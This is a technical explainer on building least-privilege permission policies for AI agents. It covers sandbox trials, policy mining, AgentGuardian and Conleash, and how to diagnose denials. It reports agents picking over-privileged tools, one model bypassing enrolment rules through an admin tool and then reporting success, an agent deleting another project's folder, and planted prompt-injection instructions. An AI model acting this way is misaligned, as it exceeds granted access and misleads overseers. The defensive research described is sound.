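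If the agent opened a file that nono normally protects, such as one holding credentials, the draft profile includes an exception for it. nono saves such exceptions only after a separate confirmation prompt, which defaults to no. The prompt for an ordinary update to an existing profile defaults to yes.

nolabs has now deprecated `nono learn`. Since version 0.50.1, according to the program's own message, users should run the agent with `nono run`, which keeps it in the sandbox, reports denials and offers to add the missing permissions to the profile. In other words, nono has moved from an open trial to a closed one. The old command still works for now, though on macOS users have to ask for it with an extra option, and nolabs plans to remove it in version 1.0. Version 0.64.1 of nono still contains the code.

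### Drafting a policy from AWS logs

IAM Access Analyzer does a similar job for cloud permissions. It works from CloudTrail, the AWS log of account activity, and needs no special run. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation* describes how an administrator picks a user or role (an identity that a person or program can take on) and a period of up to 90 days. The tool then drafts a policy from the recorded activity. The administrator reviews and completes the draft, attaches it to the role, and removes the broader policy it replaces.

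AWS documents what the draft can miss.

- The tool doesn't identify individual "data events", such as reading or writing a file in S3, the AWS storage service. For an agent that publishes a website from S3, this is a large part of the job.
- CloudTrail doesn't track `iam:PassRole`, the permission to hand a role to an AWS service, so the draft never includes it.
- For some services the tool can tell only that the role used the service. The administrator has to choose the actions.
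- The draft has placeholders where the names of particular resources should go. Someone has to fill them in.
- The tool also reads the log entries for denied actions. If the agent tried something it wasn't allowed to do, the draft may give it that permission.

The missing details can make the final policy broad. AWS's *Generating a policy based on access activity* walks through an example in which the edited policy allows every action in S3 and in EC2, the service for renting virtual machines, on every resource. AWS then advises the administrator to search the log for the specific actions and resources, although the tool was meant to save that work. AWS also recommends choosing the shortest possible period so that the tool finishes sooner, but a shorter period is more likely to miss rare tasks.

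Access Analyzer is a hosted service, so a team can't install or pin a particular version, and the documentation describes how it works now. What it can identify differs between AWS services, so a team should look up the services its agent uses before planning a trial around the tool.

### Comparing closed and open trials

Closed trials cause far more breakages. The documentation agent needs nine permissions for its first routine run. If it starts with none, it may be denied them one at a time. If a developer takes ten minutes to answer each denial, the run will wait an hour and a half. An overnight run may not finish at all. An open trial could record the same nine permissions in one uninterrupted run.

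Few teams start from zero. They usually add to a ready-made profile, but they can still forget something basic. Niklas, a developer who writes a newsletter about his work, left local network ports out of his nono profile, so his agent couldn't reach the application he was using it to build.

An open trial is more dangerous than a closed one while it runs. Without a sandbox, an agent can usually do whatever the person who started it can do. Help Net Security gives the example of a coding agent that opens a configuration file and finds a working cloud key in plain text. A mistaken command or a planted instruction could then lead the agent to use that key against the company's systems. In a closed trial, the agent can misuse only what someone has already approved, although this advantage shrinks as approvals accumulate.

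The log of a closed trial shows where the agent got stuck but, like SELinux in enforcing mode, not what it would have done next. If the agent then tries another approach, this sometimes shows that the task didn't need the permission. But the agent may also choose a bad substitute, such as editing the finished web pages and leaving their source files out of date. That run would end without an error, so the team has to check the result as well as the log.

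An open trial also records unnecessary actions, which may be common with some models. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios. Six of the agents chose an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time, even though a less powerful one would have been enough. A policy drafted from a log of such choices would list the more powerful tool as required.

AWS's general guidance allows customers to begin with broad permissions, but its guidance for agents, *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries*, recommends starting with none and adding only what each task requires. It also recommends drafting policies from logs with Access Analyzer, which is compatible with starting closed because a team can later use the logs to find permissions that the agent doesn't use. Together with the change in nono, this suggests that a closed trial is the better default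 for an agent. An open trial is reasonable if the whole environment is disposable, or if interruptions would make a closed trial useless.

### What a clean trial requires

The agent should work in test accounts. According to AWS, many customers give a test user broad permissions and have it perform a set of tasks for a short time to see what access those tasks need. For the documentation agent, the team could create a separate GitHub account that can reach only a copy of the repository, so that even a token with the full `repo` scope would expose only that copy.

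The data should be a copy too, without real passwords or keys. The team should restore the copy before each run. Otherwise a package downloaded in the first run may still be on the machine in the second, and the second run's log won't show that the agent needs to download it.

The agent's inputs should be harmless, as Provos assumed for Systrace's training. A team can use bug reports and web pages that its members have read. It should keep untrusted material for separate tests with the policy enforced, and not add permissions just because the agent asked for them in those tests.

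Finally, the team needs a fixed upper limit on what anyone can grant during the trial, to limit the harm if a developer approves a bad request. On AWS this can be a permission boundary, which holds even if someone changes the role's own policy. AWS warns that without one, an agent able to edit policies could give itself more permissions. Explicit deny rules set a similar limit in AppArmor's complain mode.

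The limit should also cover combinations, because a closed trial adds permissions one at a time and each may look harmless by itself. Parkinson and colleagues suggest a ceiling that forbids an agent from having untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to change things or send them outside in the same session. If the documentation agent had read bug reports from strangers and then private source code, it could not get permission to publish the site in that session. Giving up its access to the code would not help, because what it has read stays in its context, the text the model is working from.

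A test environment never quite matches the real one, so the team can't copy the resulting policy across unchanged. Account, storage and host names will differ, and some permissions may be needed only for the test. For example, if the team runs its practice site at a private network address, OpenShell will need an entry for that address, but the team should leave that entry out of the live site's policy.

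## Turning recorded actions into rules

A trial produces a log of specific actions, but the policy has to cover actions that haven't happened yet. Rules that match only the recorded actions are too narrow, and rules with wildcards can be too broad. AppArmor lets the administrator choose how broad each rule should be. Newer methods try to infer this from the log or from individual approvals.

### Three policies from one log

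Suppose the documentation agent read these five files during its trial:

```
docs/install.md
docs/upgrade.md
docs/releases/2.3.md
docs/releases/2.4.md
docs/config/site.yml
```

Next month the product reaches version 2.5, and the agent will need to read `docs/releases/2.5.md`. The `config` folder also holds `deploy-key.yml`, a credential that the hosting service uses and the agent never needs to open. The table compares three policies the team could write. The asterisks work as they do in AppArmor, so a double asterisk also covers subfolders.

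| Policy | Recorded files allowed | `releases/2.5.md` (needed) | `config/deploy-key.yml` (not needed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five exact paths | 5 of 5 | Denied | Denied |
| `docs/*.md`, `docs/releases/*.md` and `docs/config/site.yml` | 5 of 5 | Allowed | Denied |
| `docs/**` | 5 of 5 | Allowed | Allowed |

The exact paths grant too little access, and the double asterisk grants too much. But all three policies allow everything in the log, so replaying the trial would not tell them apart. The middle policy looks best only to someone who knows that release notes come in a numbered series and that the `config` folder contains a key. Even that policy would let the agent read a draft about an unannounced security flaw if someone saved it in the releases folder.

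### Mining access rules from incomplete logs

Companies had this problem with their employees' permissions before they had it with agents. Some use attribute-based access control (ABAC), in which rules refer to attributes of the person and the resource. For example, a rule might let editors change any page that belongs to their own department. Writing a whole policy this way is slow, so researchers have developed policy mining algorithms, which extract the rules from existing records. *An Automatic Attribute Based Access Control Policy Extraction from Access Logs* (2020) defines the task as turning a log of access decisions, together with the attributes of the people and resources in it, into a set of rules that should do well on measures such as size and correctness.

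If the input is a complete list of who may do what, any extra permission is a mistake, and an earlier algorithm by Xu and Stoller discarded every candidate rule that granted one. In *Mining Attribute-Based Access Control Policies from Logs*, Xu and Stoller (2014) adapted the algorithm to logs, which give "only a lower bound on the entitlements" because people may be entitled to things they haven't used yet. Rules that granted only the logged permissions would just repeat the log, so the adapted algorithm accepts some extra permissions, or over-assignments, and weighs them when it scores a rule. Xu and Stoller compare this to learning from positive examples alone.

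A simplified score shows how the choice works. Let $R$ be a set of rules, $P(R)$ the permissions they grant and $L$ the permissions used in the log. The miner looks for the rules with the lowest cost,

$$C(R) = |R| + w\,|P(R)\setminus L| + v\,|L\setminus P(R)|.$$

The first term counts the rules, since a short policy is easier to read. The second penalises permissions that nobody used in the trial, and the third penalises recorded actions that the policy would deny. The third term matters when the log contains mistakes. *Efficient and Extensible Policy Mining for Relationship-Based Access Control* (2019) notes that access logs can be noisy as well as incomplete, so a miner may do better to leave a few entries out, although this causes an under-grant if those entries were legitimate.

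All three policies for the documentation agent cover the whole log, so their third term is zero. If the `docs` folder and its subfolders contain 60 files and the middle policy allows 14 of them, that policy grants nine unrecorded permissions and `docs/**` grants 55.

| Weight $w$ | Five exact paths | Middle policy | `docs/**` | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 | 3.09 | 1.55 | `docs/**` |
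| 0.1 | 5 | 3.9 | 6.5 | Middle policy |
| 0.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 28.5 | Five exact paths |

The same log produces a different policy for each weight placed on avoiding unused permissions. The team therefore has to choose the weight, and an algorithm can only apply that choice consistently.

The score also gives every unrecorded file the same weight, so the deployment key counts no more than an old tutorial. A team could give sensitive files a much higher weight, but it would have to identify them first. An over-assignment also isn't necessarily an over-grant, because some of the nine unrecorded files may be pages that the agent will have to edit next week.

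Cotrini, Weghorn and Basin designed Rhapsody in 2018 to mine policies from sparse logs, which record only a small part of what people may do. According to *A Decision Tree Learning Approach for Mining Relationship-Based Access Control Policies* (2019), its running time is sensitive to the number of features it considers. Cotrini and colleagues later built a framework that can produce miners for many policy languages, but in their experiments those miners gave lower-quality policies than miners customised for a single language. An agent's log mixes file paths, web addresses and email recipients, so a separate method for each may work better than one method for everything.

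### How AgentGuardian learns a policy

*AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to AI agents. It learns a separate policy for each tool from a supervised "staging phase", in which people give the agent ordinary, valid requests. The process has five steps.

1. **Record the runs.** A monitoring tool saves the prompts that the model receives, its reasoning and its output. AgentGuardian extracts the sequence of tool calls from these.
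2. **Build a graph of allowed sequences.** It connects one tool to another only if the second directly followed the first in at least one recorded run. For example, a research agent may list files, then read one or more of them, then search the web. A run that leaves the graph breaks the policy.
3. **Turn each call into numbers.** AgentGuardian represents each call by 150 numbers, called an embedding. Six cover the time of day, delays and the amount of text processed. The other 144 encode the tool's input (64), the model's reasoning (32), the result (32) and the type of tool (16), in such a way that similar texts get similar numbers.
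4. **Group similar calls.** A clustering algorithm puts calls with similar embeddings together. It can then merge related groups. With a travel agent, New York, Washington and Chicago might start out separately and end up in a group for American cities.
5. **Write a rule for each group.** For numerical values, AgentGuardian sets limits based on what it observed. For text, it looks for shared beginnings and endings and drafts regular expressions, which are patterns that describe a set of strings. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then merges the drafts into a smaller set.

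When the agent later calls a tool with text $x$ and numerical attributes $a$, the policy allows the call if

$$G \;\wedge\; \bigvee_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(T_k(x) \wedge N_k(a)\bigr).$$

Here $G$ means that the sequence of tools so far follows the graph, and $T_k$ and $N_k$ are the text pattern and the numerical limits for group $k$. The call has to satisfy both the text pattern and the numerical limits of at least one group. If it doesn't, AgentGuardian raises an alert and reports the violation to the model. In serious cases it can stop the agent.

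Steps 4 and 5 don't fit together perfectly, because the grouping depends largely on meaning and a regular expression matches spelling. New York, Washington and Chicago share no useful prefix or suffix, so a pattern that covers all three must either list them or be loose enough to accept many other words.

The method also assumes that nothing harmful happens during staging, as Provos assumed for Systrace's training. Abaev and colleagues suggest removing rare inputs by hand or with a minimum-frequency threshold. A threshold is risky for the documentation agent because it could remove the only rollback in the log along with a genuine anomaly.

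### How well the learned policies worked

Abaev and colleagues tested AgentGuardian on two applications that run on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The Knowledge Assistant researches a topic and emails a summary, and IT Support diagnoses computer faults. For each application, they generated 100 benign requests, used 60 to learn the policy and kept 40 for testing. They also wrote ten requests per application that contained wrong values or instructions meant to mislead the agent.

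| Outcome | Knowledge Assistant | IT Support | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading requests accepted | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 20 |
| Benign requests wrongly rejected | 5 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 80 |
| Benign requests that failed because the model made an error | 4 of 40 | 2 of 40 | 6 of 80 |

In the six cases in the last row, GPT-4.1 invented file names or proposed irrelevant tools, and AgentGuardian flagged all six. Abaev and colleagues count these cases separately because flagging them was correct, which is fair when judging the policy. But for users, 14 of 80 ordinary requests went wrong. GPT-4o mini, a weaker model, made 37 model errors of this kind across the two applications, compared with six for GPT-4.1.

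Twenty misleading requests are too few to estimate precisely how often such requests get through. Two of the 20 did, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 32%. Even the perfect score on the Knowledge Assistant is compatible with a true rate of up to 31%. The rate of wrongly rejected benign requests is somewhat better established, at roughly 4% to 19%.

Those ranges account only for chance variation in sampling requests of the same kind, and the published examples are fairly easy to catch. One contains an email address with two @ signs, and another contains an address with none. An attacker who wanted to steal a report would supply a working address. The benign examples include an ordinary Gmail address, and a pattern loose enough to cover it might also accept the attacker's Gmail account.

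Four of the eight wrong rejections involved unusually long inputs or processing times. The other four involved sequences of tools that the learned graph did not include, and Abaev and colleagues conclude that they needed a broader sample of runs. None came from the text patterns, which may fit the agents' work well or may be so loose that they accept almost anything.

### Testing a published rule

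The paper prints one complete rule, for the file-reading tool used by a research agent in the Knowledge Assistant. According to the caption, the rule limits the agent to `.txt` files in two folders, Cars and AI. In the AI folder, file names must also start with `ai` and end with `-2025`.

The printed pattern seems to allow much more. A path has to match only one of its three alternatives, and the third appears to match any path that starts with `./`, contains no spaces and ends in `.txt`. If so, the agent could open `./HR/salaries.txt` and also `./../private/keys.txt`, where the two dots lead out of the working folder. The narrower alternatives would then matter only for paths that contain spaces.

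The figure may contain a mistake. Another plausible explanation is that the agent also read files outside the two folders named in the caption, since the benign requests included a folder called Cardiology. A very general third alternative would cover those files and satisfy the instruction to keep every legitimate input covered, but it would conflict with the aim of a set without overlaps.

The same rule allows reading only between 07:33 and 20:25, limits taken from the times AgentGuardian observed. If someone started the agent at 07:30, the policy would deny its first attempt to read a file. So the rule probably lets the agent read too many files and restricts the hours too tightly.

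A team can catch the first kind of error with a short list of actions that the policy should deny. For the documentation agent, the list could include reading the deployment key, reading a file in another project and following a path that contains `..`. The trial log can't provide these examples because it consists mostly of legitimate actions. Someone has to write them, preferably before seeing the drafted pattern, and test every new version of the policy against them.

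### Why more samples can make a pattern narrower

Abaev and colleagues also learned policies from 10, 30 and 60 samples. For a file-writing tool, the pattern learned from 10 samples accepted any text, while the pattern learned from 60 was much tighter.

Recording more actions can produce narrower rules. Suppose the documentation agent's first two recorded writes are to `docs/install.md` and `build/index.html`. The paths have no beginning or ending in common, so a method that must cover both with a single pattern may produce one that matches everything. After 30 writes to each folder, the method can separate the paths into two groups and create one pattern for Markdown files in `docs` and another for web pages in `build`.

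Exact-match learning goes the other way. After $n$ samples, the policy is simply the set of recorded actions, $P_n = \{x_1, \dots, x_n\}$, and therefore

$$P_n \subseteq P_{n+1}.$$

Another sample can add a permission but never remove one. A policy built this way starts by denying nearly everything and allows more as the trial continues.

If a team ends the trial too early, the exact policy will cause breakages, while the pattern may leave the agent with far more access than it needs, without producing any errors.

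Testing only on benign inputs does not reveal the second problem, because a policy that blocked nothing would get a perfect score. Abaev and colleagues considered learning policies from small subsets of inputs and testing them on the rest, but found this impractical because the patterns from ten samples matched every possible input.

Abaev and colleagues' published evidence for the narrowing effect compares patterns for only one tool, so the number 60 shouldn't be taken as a target. The language model that does the final merging might also produce a different pattern from the same drafts. For some inputs, more samples may not help. The IT Support application accepts free-text complaints, and one misleading request described a slow computer and then asked the agent to list all users on the network. Abaev and colleagues acknowledge that regular expressions can't reliably separate harmless free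 text from hostile instructions. For such inputs, restricting the commands the agent may run afterwards makes more sense than restricting the words a person may write.

### Widening a single approval

A closed trial produces evidence one denial at a time, so a team may want to turn a single approval into a more general rule. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) describe a system that does this, Conleash, in *Options, Not Clicks*. It sits between an agent and its tools and works with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting the two.

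Many agents let users allow a tool once or always. The second option covers every later use of the tool, whatever file or recipient is involved. If Conleash instead saved the exact action, its rules would be too narrow. Li and colleagues point out that agents often vary small details such as temporary file names, so the list of rules would keep growing and the prompts would continue.

Conleash describes each call by four properties: where the data comes from ($l_i$), where it goes ($l_o$), whether it is sensitive ($\tau$), and what the call does ($E$), such as reading, writing or deleting. Together they form a boundary, $\varphi$. A new call falls within an approved boundary $\varphi'$ only if it is no broader in any of the four:

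$$\varphi \sqsubseteq \varphi' \iff l_i \sqsubseteq l_i' \,\wedge\, l_o \sqsubseteq l_o' \,\wedge\, \tau \subseteq \tau' \,\wedge\, E \subseteq E'.$$

If no approved boundary covers the call, Conleash asks the user and offers boundaries of different widths. For `/project/src/lib/utils.py`, it can offer that file, every file in the `lib` folder, or everything below `src`. Conleash saves the user's choice as a rule. Widening the location doesn't change the rule's other properties, so a rule for reading the whole folder still doesn't let the agent write there.

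The separate label for sensitive data helps protect the documentation agent's key. Suppose the agent asks to read `docs/config/site.yml` and a developer allows reading throughout that folder. An ordinary wildcard would then let the agent open `deploy-key.yml`. Under Conleash, the approval covers only data that isn't sensitive, so trying to read the key would trigger another prompt, provided Conleash has labelled it correctly. Users can also state prohibitions in ordinary language, such as never sending files outside the project to external recipients. Conleash turns these into deny rules that later approvals can't override.

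Li and colleagues' ideal rule set closely resembles the goal of policy mining. They suggest looking for the fewest rules that reproduce every past decision. Taken literally, this sets $w$ to zero in the cost formula and favours the broadest rule that no past refusal contradicts. Conleash lets the user choose from a few widths instead of running that search, which leaves the trade-off to someone who may know what else is in the folder.

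They evaluated Conleash in three ways.

| Test | Material | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 984 sequences with 3,538 tool calls | 98.2% of decisions correct |
| Real sessions | 1,435 tool calls from 6 developers | 278 of 291 boundary crossings detected |
| User study | 16 people | 41.9% of tool calls allowed without a new prompt |

A language model generated the benchmark sequences, and the researchers found the correct answers by simulating the approval process. The 98.2% therefore mainly shows that the software applies its own definition of a boundary accurately. It doesn't measure how often a widened rule grants something the agent will never need. Accuracy was somewhat lower where calls differed only in the file or folder, as in the list of five paths. On these sequences, Conleash got every decision right in 87.8% of those that used a single MCP server and 81.8% of those that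 used several.

The real sessions have a similar limitation, because Li and colleagues identified the 291 crossings with Conleash's own definition. A rule that always allows a tool detected none of them, as expected, since it ignores the details of each call. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model judges each action, detected six. Li and colleagues explain that auto mode looks for actions that are dangerous in themselves, while many crossings were routine actions in the wrong place. In one session, an agent that had been working on project A deleted a folder belonging to project B.

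In the user study, participants chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with Conleash and 13.3% with the usual tool-level prompts. Conleash's permissions were narrower, since each had a boundary. But the percentages don't measure whether participants chose boundaries of the right width. A participant who always picked the widest folder would also have raised Conleash's percentage.

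Conleash uses a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to label each call, and a logic program to make the decision. The decision takes 8.2 milliseconds, but the labelling takes 4.69 seconds unless Conleash can reuse an earlier result. Labels can also be inconsistent. In some benchmark sequences with several servers, the model labelled a later call more strictly than an earlier call to the same tool, so Conleash prompted the user unnecessarily.

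A system can also generalise from past decisions without writing rules. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a system to predict whether a user would allow an agent to access particular data. Its predictions were 85.1% accurate overall and 66.9% for users with no recorded decisions. One to four earlier decisions improved accuracy by 10.8%. Such a system may spare users many permission prompts, but a team can't read its predictions in advance as it can read a list of rules. Li and colleagues object that a prediction cannot guarantee that a critical restriction will hold.

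*Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform for comparing ways of involving users in permission decisions. Six permission assistants were tested in three scenarios with three kinds of simulated user, and no design was best in every setting. One assistant turns a single decision into a broader rule, and *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) cites the Janus results as evidence that a rule suited to one case may not suit a later one. Tests with simulated users can show that a rule doesn't suit later cases, but they are weaker evidence of how often real people would choose such a rule.

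A saved approval should therefore be easy to change. The documentation team might approve the whole `config` folder when it contains only `site.yml`. If someone adds the deployment key a month later, the rule will cover a file that didn't exist when the team approved the folder. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and found two, IsolateGPT and GAAP, that ask users to decide and then apply their answers to later requests. They also found that commercial agents let users modify their policies over time, while the research proposals largely don't address this.

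## Diagnosing a denial and choosing the smallest fix

Adding a rule may be the wrong response to a denial in a closed trial. In Red Hat's Apache example, the better fix was to restore a file's label. When the agent does need a new permission, several rules would usually end the denial, and some allow far more than others.

### Four questions about a denial

To judge a denial, the team has to know which program or account made the request, what operation it attempted, and which resource it tried to access. OpenShell's structured denials include most of this information. If the message is only "permission denied", someone has to find these details first. The team can then work through four questions in order.

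1. Did the task need the action? To find out, the team can leave the block in place and run the task a few more times. If the agent does the job properly without the action, the policy can stay as it is.
2. Would a lesser permission do? An agent that tries to open a file for editing may only need to read it. Sometimes it needs no new permission at all, because a developer can correct a setting or supply the missing file.
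3. Was the action a mistake, or did untrusted content prompt it? The team has to check what the agent had read before it acted. An action can look necessary only because the agent is already following an instruction planted in a bug report.
4. What is the narrowest rule that lets the task finish?

Starting with the last question is tempting because it is the only one that gets the agent working again straight away.

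### From a denial to a rule

Suppose someone asks the documentation agent to add a network diagram to the installation page. The agent edits the page and starts the build, and the policy blocks a download:

```
program:  site-build
request:  GET packages.example/diagram-plugin/index.json
result:   denied, no matching rule
```

The site's settings file lists the plugin, but the machine doesn't have it. The team runs the task three more times with the download still blocked. Two of the builds fail. In the third run, the agent removes the plugin from the settings and pastes in a picture of the diagram. The site builds, but nobody can edit the diagram later, so the team decides the task does need the plugin.

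A developer could install the plugin by hand so that the agent wouldn't need network access, but the plugin changes often and the team wants the agent to keep it up to date. The team also checks where the plugin's name came from. The repository's history shows that a developer added it months ago. If the name had come from a stranger's bug report, the team should have stopped there, because installing a package can run its author's code.

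Only now does the team compare rules.

| Rule | Does the build work? | What else the rule allows |
|---|---|---|
| Any request to any host | Yes | Sending any file the agent can read to anyone |
| Any request to `packages.example` | Yes | Downloading any package, and publishing packages if the agent has a token |
| GET requests from `site-build` to `packages.example/diagram-plugin/**` | Yes | Other versions of the plugin, including a bad one |
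| GET requests from `site-build` to that one `index.json` | No | Nothing |

The third rule is the narrowest that works. The last rule allows only the exact request that was denied, and it fails because the build tool reads the index first and then downloads the plugin itself. As with SELinux under enforcement, the first denial stopped the tool before it could reach the second.

Before adopting the rule, the team should add two requests to its list of actions that the policy must deny (downloading a different package and publishing a package) and test the rule against them. *Detecting Access Control Misconfigurations with Change Validation* (Xiang, 2021) automates this kind of check for servers. Its test programs apply a server's own access checks before and after a change, and list the requests that the change would newly allow or deny. They found 168 vulnerabilities in 72 public Docker images,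 which are ready-to-run packages of software.

### How administrators resolve denials

System administrators have dealt with denials for decades, and they often grant too much access. *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (Xu et al., 2017) examined how they handled real cases and what went wrong. *Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes* (Shen, Shan and Zhou, 2023) reports that those cases came from online forums and mailing lists, and that in 38.1% of them the administrator's fix introduced a security misconfiguration by allowing too much access.

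The rate for all denials could well be lower, because people seldom post on a forum about a problem they solved quickly. But forums also spread bad fixes. In one discussion about the Apache web server, the top-voted answer was to turn off Apache's access control completely.

Xu and colleagues traced many of the misconfigurations to trial and error. An administrator who doesn't know the cause changes one setting after another until the request goes through. This favours broad changes, which are more likely than narrow ones to include the missing permission. Once the request works, nothing prompts the administrator to look for a smaller fix or undo the earlier guesses. A team that approves an agent's requests until the task finishes risks granting too much access in the same way.

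Xu and colleagues argue that administrators guess largely because the software gives them too little information. Shen and colleagues measured how much was missing by examining the places in the code of five widely used server programs that refuse access. Depending on the program, between 14.1% and 64.7% of those places logged nothing. Many of the messages that were logged left out the user, the operation or the resource. In PostgreSQL, a database with 12 kinds of privilege, about 65% of the messages did not name the operation.

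In one of their examples, the file server vsftpd blocked a user from downloading a video and reported only "Permission denied". The cause was a pattern in the `deny_file` setting that matched the video's name. The administrator had no way of knowing this and guessed at several fixes, some of which opened the server to more people.

Shen and colleagues built SECLOG, a tool that finds uninformative messages in a program's code and identifies what the developers could add to them. They tested the improved messages on 32 people with experience managing servers. Each person had six problems to solve, and half of the participants saw the original messages while the rest saw the improved ones. The group with the original messages made 27 insecure fixes in 96 attempts, and the other group made one. The first group also ran out of time in nearly a fifth of its attempts, while everyone in the second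 group finished.

Eight of the 27 insecure fixes came from a problem in which a database query needed the REFERENCES privilege, which lets one table refer to entries in another, but the original message didn't mention it. Some participants first tried the more familiar SELECT and CREATE privileges. When those didn't work, they granted ALL, which also lets the user change and delete data. In interviews afterwards, participants who had granted ALL looked at the improved message and said they would have granted only REFERENCES if they had seen it earlier.

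Better denial messages should help an agent's team in the same way. But they add a risk if the agent also receives them, because an agent following a planted instruction learns exactly which permission to request.

### Comparing fixes by what they allow

A clear message can identify the missing permission but leave open how to grant it. *Multiview* (Shen, Shan and Zhou, 2023) describes a tool that generates possible fixes and compares them. The tool works on a copy of the system and follows four steps.

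1. It finds the cause by switching off the access checks in one component at a time and repeating the denied request. If the request still fails with the web server's checks off, for example, Multiview moves on to the file system. It then does the same for individual folders and rules.
2. It loosens the rules responsible. It can give the user another role, allow the user more operations on the same resource, or write a separate rule for that resource.
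3. It discards any fix that allows everything a smaller fix does and more.
4. It replays other requests to show what else each remaining fix would change.

The third step depends on a definition of "smaller". Let $R(c)$ be every combination of user, operation and resource that configuration $c$ allows. Configuration $c_1$ is at least as secure as $c_2$ if

$$R(c_1) \subseteq R(c_2).$$

If both configurations end the denial and $R(c_2)$ is the larger set, Multiview can drop $c_2$. If neither set contains the other, Multiview keeps both configurations and leaves the choice to the administrator. For example, one fix might give Alice a more powerful role, while another gives all her colleagues access to one folder.

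The smallest fix isn't always the best one. In one of Shen and colleagues' cases, Alice, a sales manager, can't open a page of sales statistics because the server lets only its administrators see it. Multiview suggests adding Alice to the administrators, letting in all sales managers, letting in all sales staff, or letting in Alice alone. By the definition above, the exception for Alice is the smallest, since the other three also let her in. But if the company wants every sales manager to see the statistics, the next manager will be denied too, and the administrator will have to add another exception.

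A similar choice arises with the diagram plugin. If the documentation agent will need a new plugin every week, the team may prefer one rule that allows a list of approved plugins. That rule would be broader than the current task requires, but it might suit the agent's whole job better.

Step 4 is practical even on large systems. A university department's course websites had 5.05 billion possible requests. Multiview replayed only the 18,348 that its three proposed fixes could affect, which took 28.8 seconds.

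Shen and colleagues recruited 11 professionals and 9 graduate students to test whether Multiview helps people. Each participant worked on five problems based on real cases, with Multiview's report for two or three of them. They could also search the web. A security expert then judged whether each fix was safe in its context.

| Problem | Insecure fixes without the report | Insecure fixes with the report |
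|---|---|---|
| User in the wrong file-system group | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Server can't pass through a folder | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| User in the wrong web-server group | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Address wrongly on a blocklist | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Rules combined with the wrong logic | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| All | 22 of 50 (44.0%) | 1 of 50 (2.0%) |

In the third problem, a student volunteer needed to see this year's graduate applications. Four participants without the report added the volunteer to the admissions officers, who can also open financial records, and two others gave every student access. The only participant with the report who made an insecure fix also added the volunteer to the officers, after ignoring the section on what else the change would allow. In the second problem, three people searched for the error message and copied a forum command that opened the folders to every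 user of the machine.

Participants with the report also took 62.0% less time on average. But the security context was clear in the scenarios, which is seldom true of real denials. Multiview can also fail to find a fix. In a separate test on 112 real cases, it diagnosed 89. Of the 23 failures, 12 involved SELinux, which Multiview doesn't cover.

A team could use the same method on its agent's policy. Replaying a recorded request doesn't involve the model, so the result is the same each time. Checking that the task now finishes still takes several runs, because the model's behavior can vary between them.

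### When a weaker tool would do

Administrators tend to grant too much access when they are stuck, and agents can similarly choose tools with more privileges than they need. Parkinson and colleagues take their figures on over-privileged tools from *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026), which used 544 simulated scenarios in areas such as software, business and healthcare. Each scenario gave the agent a task and six tools, three with lower privileges and three with higher ones. Two models and then human reviewers checked that each tool could do the task alone.

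The first call to each weaker tool failed with a temporary error, such as an unreachable service, and a second call to the same tool would succeed. The stronger tools always worked the first time. Yang and colleagues counted a scenario as over-privileged if the agent used a stronger tool before trying all three weaker ones. The overall rates below follow from their results for each type of risk.

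| Model | Over-privileged scenarios |
|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 2.6% |
| GLM-5 | 8.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.7% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 37.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 43.4% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 55.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% |

Newer models have since come out and may do better. Models differ enough that a team changing its agent's model should expect a different pattern of requests.

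Temporary failures often led GPT-5.2 to choose a stronger tool. It chose one immediately in only 5 scenarios, after trying one weaker tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. In those 35 scenarios, repeating either weaker call would have completed the task.

In one scenario, a user asked a small model, Qwen3-4B, to enrol a student in a biology course. The normal enrolment tool returned an error with the advice "Please retry the request." The model instead called an administrator's tool that bypasses the enrolment rules, then reported success.

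A failure is weak evidence that the agent needs more permission. Before approving a stronger tool, the team should look for the first error in the run. If an outage caused it, the team can repeat the task once the service is working again.

A denial is weak evidence too, although this experiment doesn't measure how agents respond to one, because Yang and colleagues deliberately excluded errors such as "Permission denied". After an explicit refusal, an agent might stop and ask, or it might start the same search for a tool that works.

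### What prompts and training can change

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent to use the least powerful tool. Yang and colleagues added instructions to prefer minimal privileges and to retry at the same level before moving up. In tests on three small Qwen models, this reduced over-privileged choices, but it worked less well once the weaker tools started failing.

General safety training did not prevent over-privileged choices. Yang and colleagues tested AgentAlign, a method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests. It cut one Qwen model's score on a benchmark of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. The 544 scenarios involve ordinary tasks, so an agent trained to refuse harmful requests has no reason to refuse them.

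Yang and colleagues then trained models specifically to prefer weaker tools. They began with worked examples and continued with reinforcement learning, in which the model practises and receives a score for each attempt. Apart from small adjustments for length and efficiency, the score was

$$
r = \begin{cases}
1 & \text{if the agent finished with weaker tools only,}\\
0.3 & \text{if it tried every weaker tool but didn't finish with them,}\\
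-1 & \text{if it used a stronger tool before trying them all,}\\
0.1 & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}
$$

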